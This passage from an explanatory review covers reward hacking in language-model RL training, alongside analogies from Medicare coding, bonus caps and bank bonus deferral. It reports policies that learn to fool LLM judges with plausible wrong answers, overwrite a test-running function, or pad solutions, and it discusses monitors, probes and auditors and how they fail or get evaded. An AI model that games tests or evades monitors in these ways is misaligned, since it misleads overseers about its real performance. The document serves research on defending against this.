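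The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often they approved the program they chose with how often it passed the tests. Solving the problem first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The mathematics experiment gave the judge an advantage that developers may not have, because the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and only about 20% as a policy that couldn't reason properly. As a policy improves, its remaining errors will tend to be on problems that the judge finds hard too.

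It also requires an answer that a program can check for a match. Two good summaries of the fire report may share almost no sentences, so a judge can't reject a summary for differing from its own. The judge could list the report's main findings before reading the summary, but Zhou leaves such extensions to future work.

### Graders that share their mistakes

Rewarding only replies that several graders all accept seems like an easier way to get independence. It works well if the graders' mistakes are unrelated. Three graders that each accept half of all wrong answers would then unanimously accept only 12.5% of them.

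Suppose instead that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each grader accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each grader still accepts half of all wrong answers, but 36.5% of wrong answers now pass all three. If training teaches the policy to make only plausible mistakes, that share rises to 72.9% with the same graders.

Zhou measured something similar by giving the trained policy's answers to judges that weren't used in its training. The last row below is the product of the first three judges' rates, which is how often all three would have accepted a wrong answer if their mistakes had been independent.

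| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, all accepting | 44% | 55% |
| First three judges, if independent | 24% | 47% |

Before training, the three judges agreed on wrong answers nearly twice as often as expected by chance. After training, making the judges independent would have helped much less, because the policy's errors had become more convincing to each judge. The strict panel accepted 64% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval carried little information. These figures come from one run. The average over three runs was worse, with the panel accepting 65% of wrong answers after training.

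When the policy was rewarded for satisfying the whole panel, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 56% of them before and 85% after. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to approve answers that look more plausible, no voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer will reject the answers that all the judges find convincing.

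Training doesn't always produce these answers. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose clearly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Changing the rubric at each step

A policy can also exploit a single grader by finding one easy criterion and satisfying it in every reply. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes this exploit less reliable by leaving a random selection of criteria out of the reward. The selection changes at each training step but is the same for all 16 replies to a prompt, so the replies remain comparable.

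Their explanation is that dropping criteria makes the reward noisier for replies that depend on a single criterion. Let $d_k$ be the number of weighted points by which a reply beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, the reply's total lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k d_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one reply leads by four points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Dropping half the criteria at random reduces both leads to two points on average, but the standard deviation is two for the first reply and only one for the second. The noisier signal should slow learning from the first reply. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

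During training, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of Qwen3 policies against medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each policy's answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
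|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score, but it reduced the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Using the stronger judge to decide when to stop would therefore have helped more than continuing to train with dropout. However, the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token as the training grader, while dropout adds no grading cost.

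Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops criteria with similar wording together. It further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes, although each setting had only one run. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. No form of dropout can add a missing criterion, such as a limit on length.

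### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can look for missing or badly written criteria by trying to exploit a rubric themselves. *ImpossibleRubrics* does this with 169 tasks where the question requires a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. A language model writes the rubric, an attacker reads it and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, and a judge scores that answer against an honest one. The rubric fails if the attacker scores at least as high as the honest answer while making a claim that the evidence rules out.

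One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. The generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker's answer scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer that no probability could be estimated scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 especially hard tasks, the best generator's rubrics failed 36% of the time, while rubrics written to match the known limits of the evidence never failed. Asking generators to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence helped, but the three models tested still had failure rates of 22% to 49%.

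These percentages depend heavily on which model checks the attacks. On one set of 45 rubrics, with the same answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided whether an answer broke the rules, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark doesn't train a policy, and its attacker can read the rubric, which a policy in training usually can't. It shows that generated rubrics have exploitable gaps, but not how often a policy would find them during training.

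Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use a similar attack to repair rubrics. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker writes a reply that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the reply much worse.
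3. A repairer changes the rubric, and the system keeps the change only if the flawed reply now scores lower and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The process runs for at most seven rounds. In tests on pairs of replies where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better reply 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a reply, so most of the benefit came from testing the rubrics on actual replies.

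The researchers also trained three policies with rubrics from five methods and compared the results on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. It led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which they call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track the reward and a reference measure during training, which would have been a more direct test. The same language model acted as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it tends to miss could survive every round.

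### When a penalty deters

No repair prevents all reward hacking, so developers can also audit some of the replies and penalise those that hacked the reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. A policy doesn't need to make this comparison, because training favours whatever earns more reward on average.

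Suppose a hack raises the reward by $g$, an audit finds it with probability $q$, and a hack that is found loses $F$. Its average gain is $g-qF$, so the penalty deters it only if

$$qF>g$$

Auditing 40% of replies and recognising half of the hacks among them gives a detection probability of 0.2. With a gain of 0.3, the penalty $F$ must then be greater than 1.5. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an audit can't take away more than 1, so the developer has to find more than 30% of the hacks or allow negative rewards.

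False alarms raise the penalty required. If the audit wrongly penalises 5% of honest replies, honest replies also carry an expected penalty of $0.05F$. The condition becomes $(0.2-0.05)F>0.3$, so $F$ must exceed 2.

Large penalties also hide much of the difference between good and mediocre work when training uses group-relative advantages. Suppose three honest replies score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a hack that would have scored 0.9 gets −0.6 after a penalty of 1.5. The advantages are +0.40, +0.57, +0.75 and −1.72. The penalty discourages the hack, but training now encourages even the worst honest reply, which would have had an advantage of −1.41 if the fourth reply had been honest and scored 0.7.

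### Penalties and screening

A developer can penalise a flagged reply or screen it out so that it has no effect on the update. *Steering RL Training*, a research post, compares the two approaches using Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could replace the function that ran the tests with its own version, and it earned full reward if its program passed that version. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps without a remedy, it solved problems this way 79% of the time.

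With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced policies that were better at programming than one trained without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Some hacking persisted under screening because the policy sometimes replaced the test function but also wrote a correct program. The monitor didn't count that as hacking, so training continued to reward replacing the test function.

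The difference between screening and penalties matters more with imperfect monitors. A screened hack pushes the policy neither towards hacking nor away from it, while a hack that the monitor misses still earns a high reward. Screening therefore slows the spread of a successful hack but can't reverse it, whereas a large enough penalty can. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Screening can also fail quickly when the monitor flags most replies, because many of the few that remain may be missed hacks, which then dominate the update.

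The failed penalty run provides a real example of the deterrence condition. A correct program earned 3 points, and nearly every reply earned another 0.5 for its format. The monitor caught 90% of hacks, each of which lost the 3 points, so the average reward for hacking was

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

An honest but incorrect program earned a reward of 0.5. Correct answers were rare because the problems were hard, so hacking still earned more reward than most honest attempts. In the earlier notation, $qF$ was 2.7 and $g$ was 3. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but they did not test this.

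A monitor's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would prevent hacking. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. It still gave some protection when used as a penalty, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. A probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was right about 80% of the time and eliminated hacking in every run that used it as a penalty.

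Less accurate monitors harmed programming ability because false alarms led to good work being penalized or discarded. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely, so the reasoning above supports the advantage of penalties in stopping hacks better than the counts do.

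### Auditors that stop auditing

If the auditor is also a model in training, its own incentives matter. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues study, a *solver* produces answers and an *auditor* decides which to check. The solver's incentive to be honest is the deterrence condition again, with the probability of an audit as $q$. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for finding a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good one and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. If a share $p$ of answers is honest, the average return from a check is

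$$r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}-p\,(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}})$$

The auditor's expected reward from checking answers falls as the solver becomes more honest. When nearly every answer is good, checking lowers the auditor's net reward, so training teaches it to stop checking. The solver can then gain reward by cheating again.

Suppose an auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for a false accusation and loses 0.1 for each check. Checking is worthwhile only while fewer than 60% of answers are honest. If the solver gains 0.3 by cheating and the penalty for being caught is 1.5, neither model can gain by changing its behavior when 60% of answers are honest and the auditor checks 20% of them. Doubling the penalty halves the checking rate to 10% but leaves honesty at 60%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 10 moves the balance to 94% honest answers. Training doesn't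 necessarily settle at this balance, and the two models may keep reacting to each other instead.

Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training, using a controller that chooses among eight sets of rewards based on how well each has worked on separate problems. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that could write a program or decline to answer, and an auditor that could write a test to expose a bug. The share of problems for which the model wrote a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, it stayed around 60%.

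The experiment ran each method only once, and some of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. On a new set of programming problems, the model trained with the adaptive method gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. The experiment used real test suites to determine which programs were correct, so it doesn't show that a learned auditor could supervise essays or medical advice. Developers can also avoid the incentive problem by auditing a fixed share of replies, if they are willing to keep running checks that rarely find anything.

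### Audits that stay out of the reward

The deterrence condition treats detection as a single probability, but some hacks are easier to find than others. Suppose an obvious hack and a subtle one both gain 0.3, the penalty is 1, and the audit finds the obvious hack 90% of the time and the subtle one 10% of the time. On average, the obvious hack loses 0.6 and the subtle one gains 0.2, so training removes the first and encourages the second. If 95% of hacks are obvious at the start, the audit initially finds 86% of all hacks. That rate falls to 10% once only subtle hacks remain, and the drop in detections can be mistaken for success.

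The main objection to penalising what an audit finds is that the policy may learn to hack in ways the audit misses. In *Steering RL Training*, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs that ended in hacking, and by little or nothing in the others. In one of the runs that ended in hacking, replies grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the language-model judge made many more mistakes. There were too few runs to conclude that the policy was learning to evade the monitors. The probe's success shows that a penalty can sometimes suppress hacking before a less visible form takes over.

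Developers can keep some audits out of the reward and use them as reference measures. Zhou used a hidden answer key this way, and Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel. Developers can use the results to stop a run, repair a grader or reject a model. These decisions still select for models that pass the audit, but choosing among ten finished models applies far less pressure than rewarding millions of replies. The pressure grows if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, so a long project needs new audits as well as hidden ones.

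A hidden audit can still share the training grader's mistakes, as Qwen3-14B did in the panel experiment. The hidden answer key remained reliable because it didn't depend on how convincing an answer looked. For open-ended work, the nearest equivalent is a slower check against the evidence, such as an expert reading the whole fire report before the summary.

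## Caps on what an influenced score can pay

Unlike audits and penalties, a cap doesn't depend on someone recognising an inflated score, because it limits what any high score can earn. The US government has tried several versions of this idea in Medicare, its health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, and the insurers submit those diagnoses.

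### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

In 2025, 34.9 million people got their Medicare coverage from a private plan, under a system called Medicare Advantage. Most others use traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, explains how the plans get their money:

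1. Over a year, a plan sends the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, a record of each patient's visits and diagnoses.
2. CMS sorts the diagnoses into categories with similar costs. If a patient has several stages of one disease, only the most severe stage counts.
3. CMS combines these categories with the patient's age, sex and circumstances into a *risk score*, which compares the patient's expected cost with the national average.
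4. The following year, CMS pays the plan a base rate multiplied by the risk score.

In 2022, Medicare would have paid a plan $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. That included $6,726 for his age and circumstances and $1,284 for the diabetes. If the plan had also recorded vascular disease, the payment would have risen by $3,620 to $11,630. Among the 20 most common diagnosis categories, recording one more adds about $3,400 a year on average.

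A plan can raise its scores a long way without fraud, since the extra diagnoses may be true. Plans search old charts for missed diagnoses and arrange health assessments that turn up more, though some also submit false ones. CMS calculates what each category is worth from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to record every condition. When they leave one out, the formula attributes its cost to the conditions they did record, so those categories look more expensive than they are. A plan that records everything collects these inflated amounts as well as the payments for the additional conditions.

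### Estimates of the excess

MedPAC compares the risk scores of people in private plans with those of people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the insurance programme for people with low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. By this method, private plans' scores were 17% too high in 2023 and 14% too high in 2024, and are projected to be 10% too high in 2026. CMS already applies a correction that would reduce the 2026 excess to about 4%, or $22 billion.

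The method assumes that matched groups are equally ill, and its results are disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. Academic studies that MedPAC reviews give estimates of 17.4% and 18.6% for 2021, which are closer to MedPAC's own figures.

An independent measurement also provides some evidence. One of those studies, by Kronick and colleagues, found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues used laboratory results and medical records, and found that neither obesity nor chronic kidney disease was more common among the plans' patients. Diabetes was more common, so not every difference in the records comes from coding.

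### A growth limit, a flat cut and a shorter list

Groups of doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare's Shared Savings Program can also benefit from higher risk scores. A group earns a bonus if its patients cost less than a target, and higher scores raise the target. CMS therefore limits how much growth in risk scores it counts. If the limit is 3%, a group that raises its scores by 8% through more thorough coding gets credit for 3%, but so does a group whose patients really became 8% more expensive to treat. A group whose scores would have grown by 1% can still gain by recording more diagnoses until it reaches the limit.

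MedPAC finds that these groups code less intensively than private plans and mentions the limit as one reason. Private plans also have tools that the groups lack, including chart reviews, so the difference doesn't measure the limit's effect.

CMS cuts every risk score for private plans by the same percentage. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut more than the minimum. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) leaves the cut unchanged for another year.

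A flat cut saves money but hardly changes the incentive, because a diagnosis of vascular disease that was worth $3,620 is still worth about $3,406. The equivalent in training would have no effect. Multiplying every reward by 0.941 scales the differences between replies' rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the group-relative advantages are unchanged.

The flat cut also takes too much from some insurers. About half of those in MedPAC's analysis, with 16% of the patients, had less excess coding in 2024 than the cut removes, while eight had scores more than 20% too high. Raising the cut to about 9.3% would remove the average excess, but it would underpay the first group even more and still let the eight profit from coding.

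This affects competition between plans as well as the government's costs. MedPAC gives an example of three plans with the same patients and the same expected costs. The first has a risk score of 0.97 and gets $15 per patient per month to spend on extra benefits. The second raises its score to 1.03 by recording more diagnoses and gets $52. The third has a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, and it gets $49, so a plan gains slightly more from recording more diagnoses than from earning the top rating.

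The third response is to stop paying for the diagnoses that plans can most easily add. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the formula that drops some conditions that plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. One is angina, a type of chest pain, which the plans that coded most intensively reported 2.5 times as often.

CMS kept paying for diabetes but made the payment the same for all three of its categories. Compared with traditional Medicare, private plans had been reporting uncomplicated diabetes less often and diabetes with complications far more often. With equal payments, a plan gains nothing by moving a patient into a more severe category. It also gets nothing extra for patients who really have complications, though they probably cost more to treat.

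This response has had the largest measured effect. MedPAC estimates that the excess in 2024 would have been about 18% under the old formula and 9% under the new one. But plans can learn which diagnoses still raise their payments. When CMS introduced an earlier revision of this kind, excess coding grew faster between 2014 and 2015. The projection of 10% for 2026 does not explicitly account for plans adapting again.

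For 2027, CMS will also stop counting diagnoses that come from a chart review with no matching visit, except for patients who have switched insurers. CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.53%. It also expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.50%, which would more than offset the cut. CMS had proposed to recalculate the whole formula from newer data, but put this off to give plans more time to adjust to the last change.

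### Moving profit across a limit

A cap can also change behaviour near the limit. Many companies pay their managers a share of annual profit above some minimum, up to a maximum. Accounting rules give managers some choice about which year a cost or a sale belongs to, so they can move profit between years.

Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 5% of any profit between $10 million and $20 million. The company is heading for a profit of $24 million this year and $14 million next year, which would bring bonuses of $500,000 and $200,000. If the manager delays $4 million of profit until next year, the profits become $20 million and $18 million, and the bonuses become $500,000 and $400,000. The manager gains $200,000, though the company's total profit over the two years is the same.

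*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1985) examined accruals, the part of reported profit that doesn't come from cash received or spent. Healy found that managers tended to choose accruals that lowered profit when their bonus had reached its maximum. They also did this when profit was too low to earn any bonus, which moved profit into a later year when it might count. *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) used confidential data on bonus plans. Holthausen and his colleagues found the same behaviour at the maximum but not at the minimum, and thought Healy's method had probably produced his result there. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of caps than for the effect of minimums.

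Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that the problem is the shape of the pay schedule. If the slope changes at some level of profit, a manager can earn more by shifting profit between years. He recommends a straight line with no minimum, maximum or target. In the example, a manager who always earned 5% of profit would get the same total however the $38 million was divided between the two years. But a straight line also pays in full for profit that doesn't exist, so a manager would still have a reason to invent profit.

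Medicare's growth limit may encourage similar timing. If the limit resets each year, a group that finds enough missed diagnoses to raise its scores by 6% can record half of them this year and half next year.

A language model that receives one score per reply cannot defer its reward to a later period. But when one reply earns many rewards, limiting the size of each does little if the policy controls how many it gets.

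### Rewards for every step

When a model solves a mathematics problem in writing, a *process reward model* can score each step from 0 to 1, which gives the policy much more information than a single reward at the end. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined the sum of these scores with a reward for a correct final answer. The policy, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to write more and more steps, many of them just a single word or an emoji. Each of these added a small amount to the reward, and the total for one solution reached 146, compared with a reward of 5 for a correct answer in the main training runs.

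The researchers tested two remedies. *Clip* (which is unrelated to the clipping rule in the training algorithm) subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Here $p_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$. Good steps receive zero reward and bad steps receive negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the total.

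*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each score. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1}&\text{if }k<K-1\\ p_k&\text{if }k=K-1\\ 0&\text{if }k=K\end{cases}$$

Every score after the first cancels in the sum of these rewards, so they add up to $p_1$ however long the solution is. The same cancellation works from any step onwards, so the rewards from that step on add up to its score, and later padding can't increase that total.

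Suppose a solution has four useful steps with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and the policy then adds 50 meaningless ones that score 0.15 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the totals are:

| Reward | Four useful steps | With 50 meaningless steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.85 | 11.35 |
| Clip | 0 | −17.5 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Clip only discourages padding that scores below the threshold. Repeating a correct step that scores 0.9 does not lower the policy's reward. Two older methods did worse than Clip in tests on artificial solutions. Dividing the reward by the solution's length or subtracting a fixed amount per step could still give some kinds of repetition a higher reward than the correct solution.

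Gao and colleagues then trained the model with each reward and measured its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

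The third figure comes from the first of five passes through the data, since accuracy got worse after that. Clip and Delta repaired nearly all of the damage, but the step scores then added little. The best result is less than one percentage point above training on correct answers alone, a gap small enough to be chance on 5,000 test problems. However, the improvement recurred across the six models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters, with one exception on one measure.

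### Ceilings and saturation

A reward model that gives each reply a single score often has no fixed maximum. The simplest cap replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r,5)$, so that a reply scoring 9 gets the same reward as one scoring 5. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that lowering the cap reduced the scores a policy reached but improved its replies, according to a separate judge. Increasing the KL penalty had a similar effect.

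They recommend a smoother limit, in which the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares a reply with one that the starting model wrote for the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the starting model's reply. This is the formula that turns a difference in value into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another, with $\beta$ set to 1, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer the new reply. A reply that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98, and the reward can't exceed 1. The first two points of lead therefore add more than three times as much reward as the next four.

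In the main comparison, Gemma2-2B, Google's open 2-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy's replies with the starting model's, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score, unchanged | 0.1% |
| Score kept within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
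| Score rescaled to run from the lowest to the highest seen so far | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Training on the unchanged score ruined the model. In a later run of this kind, a user asked how a Caribbean trip compares in price with a trip to Las Vegas, and the policy praised the beaches at length without mentioning a price.

The second row shows that a cap alone isn't enough. The limits in that row probably failed because they moved with the policy. As inflated replies raised the average score, they also raised the upper limit. The rescaled reward, which always runs from 0 to 1, worked for one pass through the data. In a second pass its win rate fell, while that of Preference as Reward stayed high.

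Fu and colleagues trained these policies with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which destabilises the policy. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance in what the critic must predict to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. That limit is a million at the discount they used, $\gamma=0.999$, so the much steadier critic in their experiments is better evidence for bounding rewards than the theorem is.

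The method only slightly improved the best model found during training. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

Tests with other models and algorithms gave mixed results. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the unchanged score but not with the bounded reward. With the group-relative advantage, which needs no critic, Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unchanged score. With the bounded reward, it fell more slowly and ended near 62%. A method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model reached 74%. For a Qwen3 model that showed no reward hacking, the bounded reward did slightly worse than the unchanged score, at 81% compared with 84%.

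### Where a cap stops helping

A self-grade between 0 and 1 already has a maximum. Africa and Ting assume such a limit in their proof, and claiming a 1 still pays best. A lower maximum reduces the gain from inflation, but also the gain from good work. Suppose a policy's answers deserve grades of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often:

| Highest grade that counts | Average reward for honest grades | Reward for always claiming the maximum | Gain from inflation |
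|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A cap removes the incentive to inflate a score only if it is so low that every honest grade reaches it. With a cap that low, an honest policy also gains no reward for raising the grade of its answers from 0.4 to 0.8.

Group-relative advantages can restore an incentive that a cap was meant to weaken, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four capped rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the last reply gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if its reward had been 10. In a group of 16, a reply that scores above 15 tied replies gets 3.87, however small the difference.

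A cap still helps when the replies in a group differ widely. Suppose four replies score 0, 1, 2 and 8 points above the reference, and most of the last reply's lead comes from exploiting the reward model.

| Lead over the reference | Advantage with no cap | Advantage with Preference as Reward | Advantage with a ceiling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.88 | −1.49 | −1.51 |
| 1 | −0.56 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
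| 2 | −0.24 | +0.55 | +0.90 |
| 8 | +1.69 | +1.19 | +0.90 |

Without a cap, the exploit raises the average reward so much that the good third reply falls below it. The saturating reward corrects that but is still higher for the exploit than for the good reply. With the ceiling, both replies get the same reward.

Suppose that later in training the four replies lead by 3, 4, 5 and 8 points. Preference as Reward compresses them into the range from 0.95 to 1, but dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads them out again, into advantages of −1.62, +0.01, +0.63 and +0.98. The exploit has the highest advantage by a clear margin. This may be one reason why the bounded reward helped Llama less in the group-relative runs, although Fu and colleagues attribute it to the missing critic and no experiment separates the two explanations. Developers can avoid this effect by not dividing by the standard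 deviation. The ceiling at 2 also avoids it, because all four replies get the same reward and the group produces no update.

The cap should therefore be set where higher scores stop indicating better replies, and finding that point requires a reference measure. When Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts, the two agreed fairly well until the predicted chance of a reply winning reached about 80% (a lead of about 1.4 points). Above that, a higher score was a much weaker sign of a better reply. The point will differ for other reward models, and it may move as the policy finds new ways to score well.

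In the fire example, the grader gave the four summaries 6, 8, 7 and 3. A ceiling at 6 turns these scores into 6, 6, 6 and 3, and the advantages become +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. Training still pushes the policy away from the worst summary, and the second summary gets no extra reward for its false claim of completeness. But the first summary, which leads with the sprinklers, also gets no more reward than the second and third. Once every summary scores at least 6, the capped scores are all equal and the policy stops learning from them. If the developers raise the ceiling to get more improvement, the false claim can increase the reward again.

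## Delayed reward and later correction

A cap limits the reward for a high score but does not show whether the work deserved it. When later evidence will show this, designers can hold back part of the reward until the evidence arrives, or give the reward at once and correct it afterwards. Regulators required banks to use both methods after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

### Bonuses on profits that may not last

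A bank's annual profit is partly an estimate, because the bank counts the interest on a loan long before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. Suppose a banker makes risky loans that bring in £10 million a year for three years and then lose £50 million in the fourth. With a bonus of 5% of each year's profit, the banker collects £1.5 million without anyone falsifying anything, even though the loans lose the bank £20 million overall.

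In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, adopted principles to reduce such incentives. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) describes how governments then began to regulate when bankers get their bonuses. Under *deferral*, the bank sets the bonus now but pays part of it later. *Malus* lets the bank reduce the deferred part before it vests, meaning before the employee becomes entitled to it. *Clawback* makes the employee return money the bank has already paid.

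Suppose the bank in the example defers 40% of each £500,000 bonus and pays that part in four equal annual instalments. When the loans fail in the fourth year, the banker has already received £1.05 million and is still owed £450,000, so malus can cancel at most 30% of the bonuses. The bank has to recover the rest through clawback, from someone who may have spent the money or left. A report for the European Commission by the institute for financial services (2016) described deferral and malus as effective incentives even at that early stage, but found problems with clawback clauses.

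### Current rules in the UK and the EU

The UK rules apply to "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risk. Until October 2025, banks had to defer part of their bonuses, for at least seven years for certain senior managers and five for other risk takers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), a joint statement with the UK's other main financial regulator, cut the minimum to four years for all risk takers. It also lowered the deferred share to 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so a bank must defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, compared with £600,000 before. Some senior managers used to wait until the third year for their first instalment, but banks can now pay in instalments from the start.

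The Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), sets a minimum clawback period of seven years, which can extend to ten for senior managers. Lower-paid risk takers with small bonuses are exempt from deferral and have shorter clawback periods. Banks should consider reducing or recovering a bonus after misbehaviour, a serious error, a sharp fall in performance or a failure of risk management, even one that caused no loss. This applies to managers who should have noticed a problem as well as those who caused it. During an investigation, the bank should freeze the employee's outstanding payments.

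EU law also requires banks to defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large. The deferral must last at least four to five years, according to the consultancy Mercer. The law caps bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agree.

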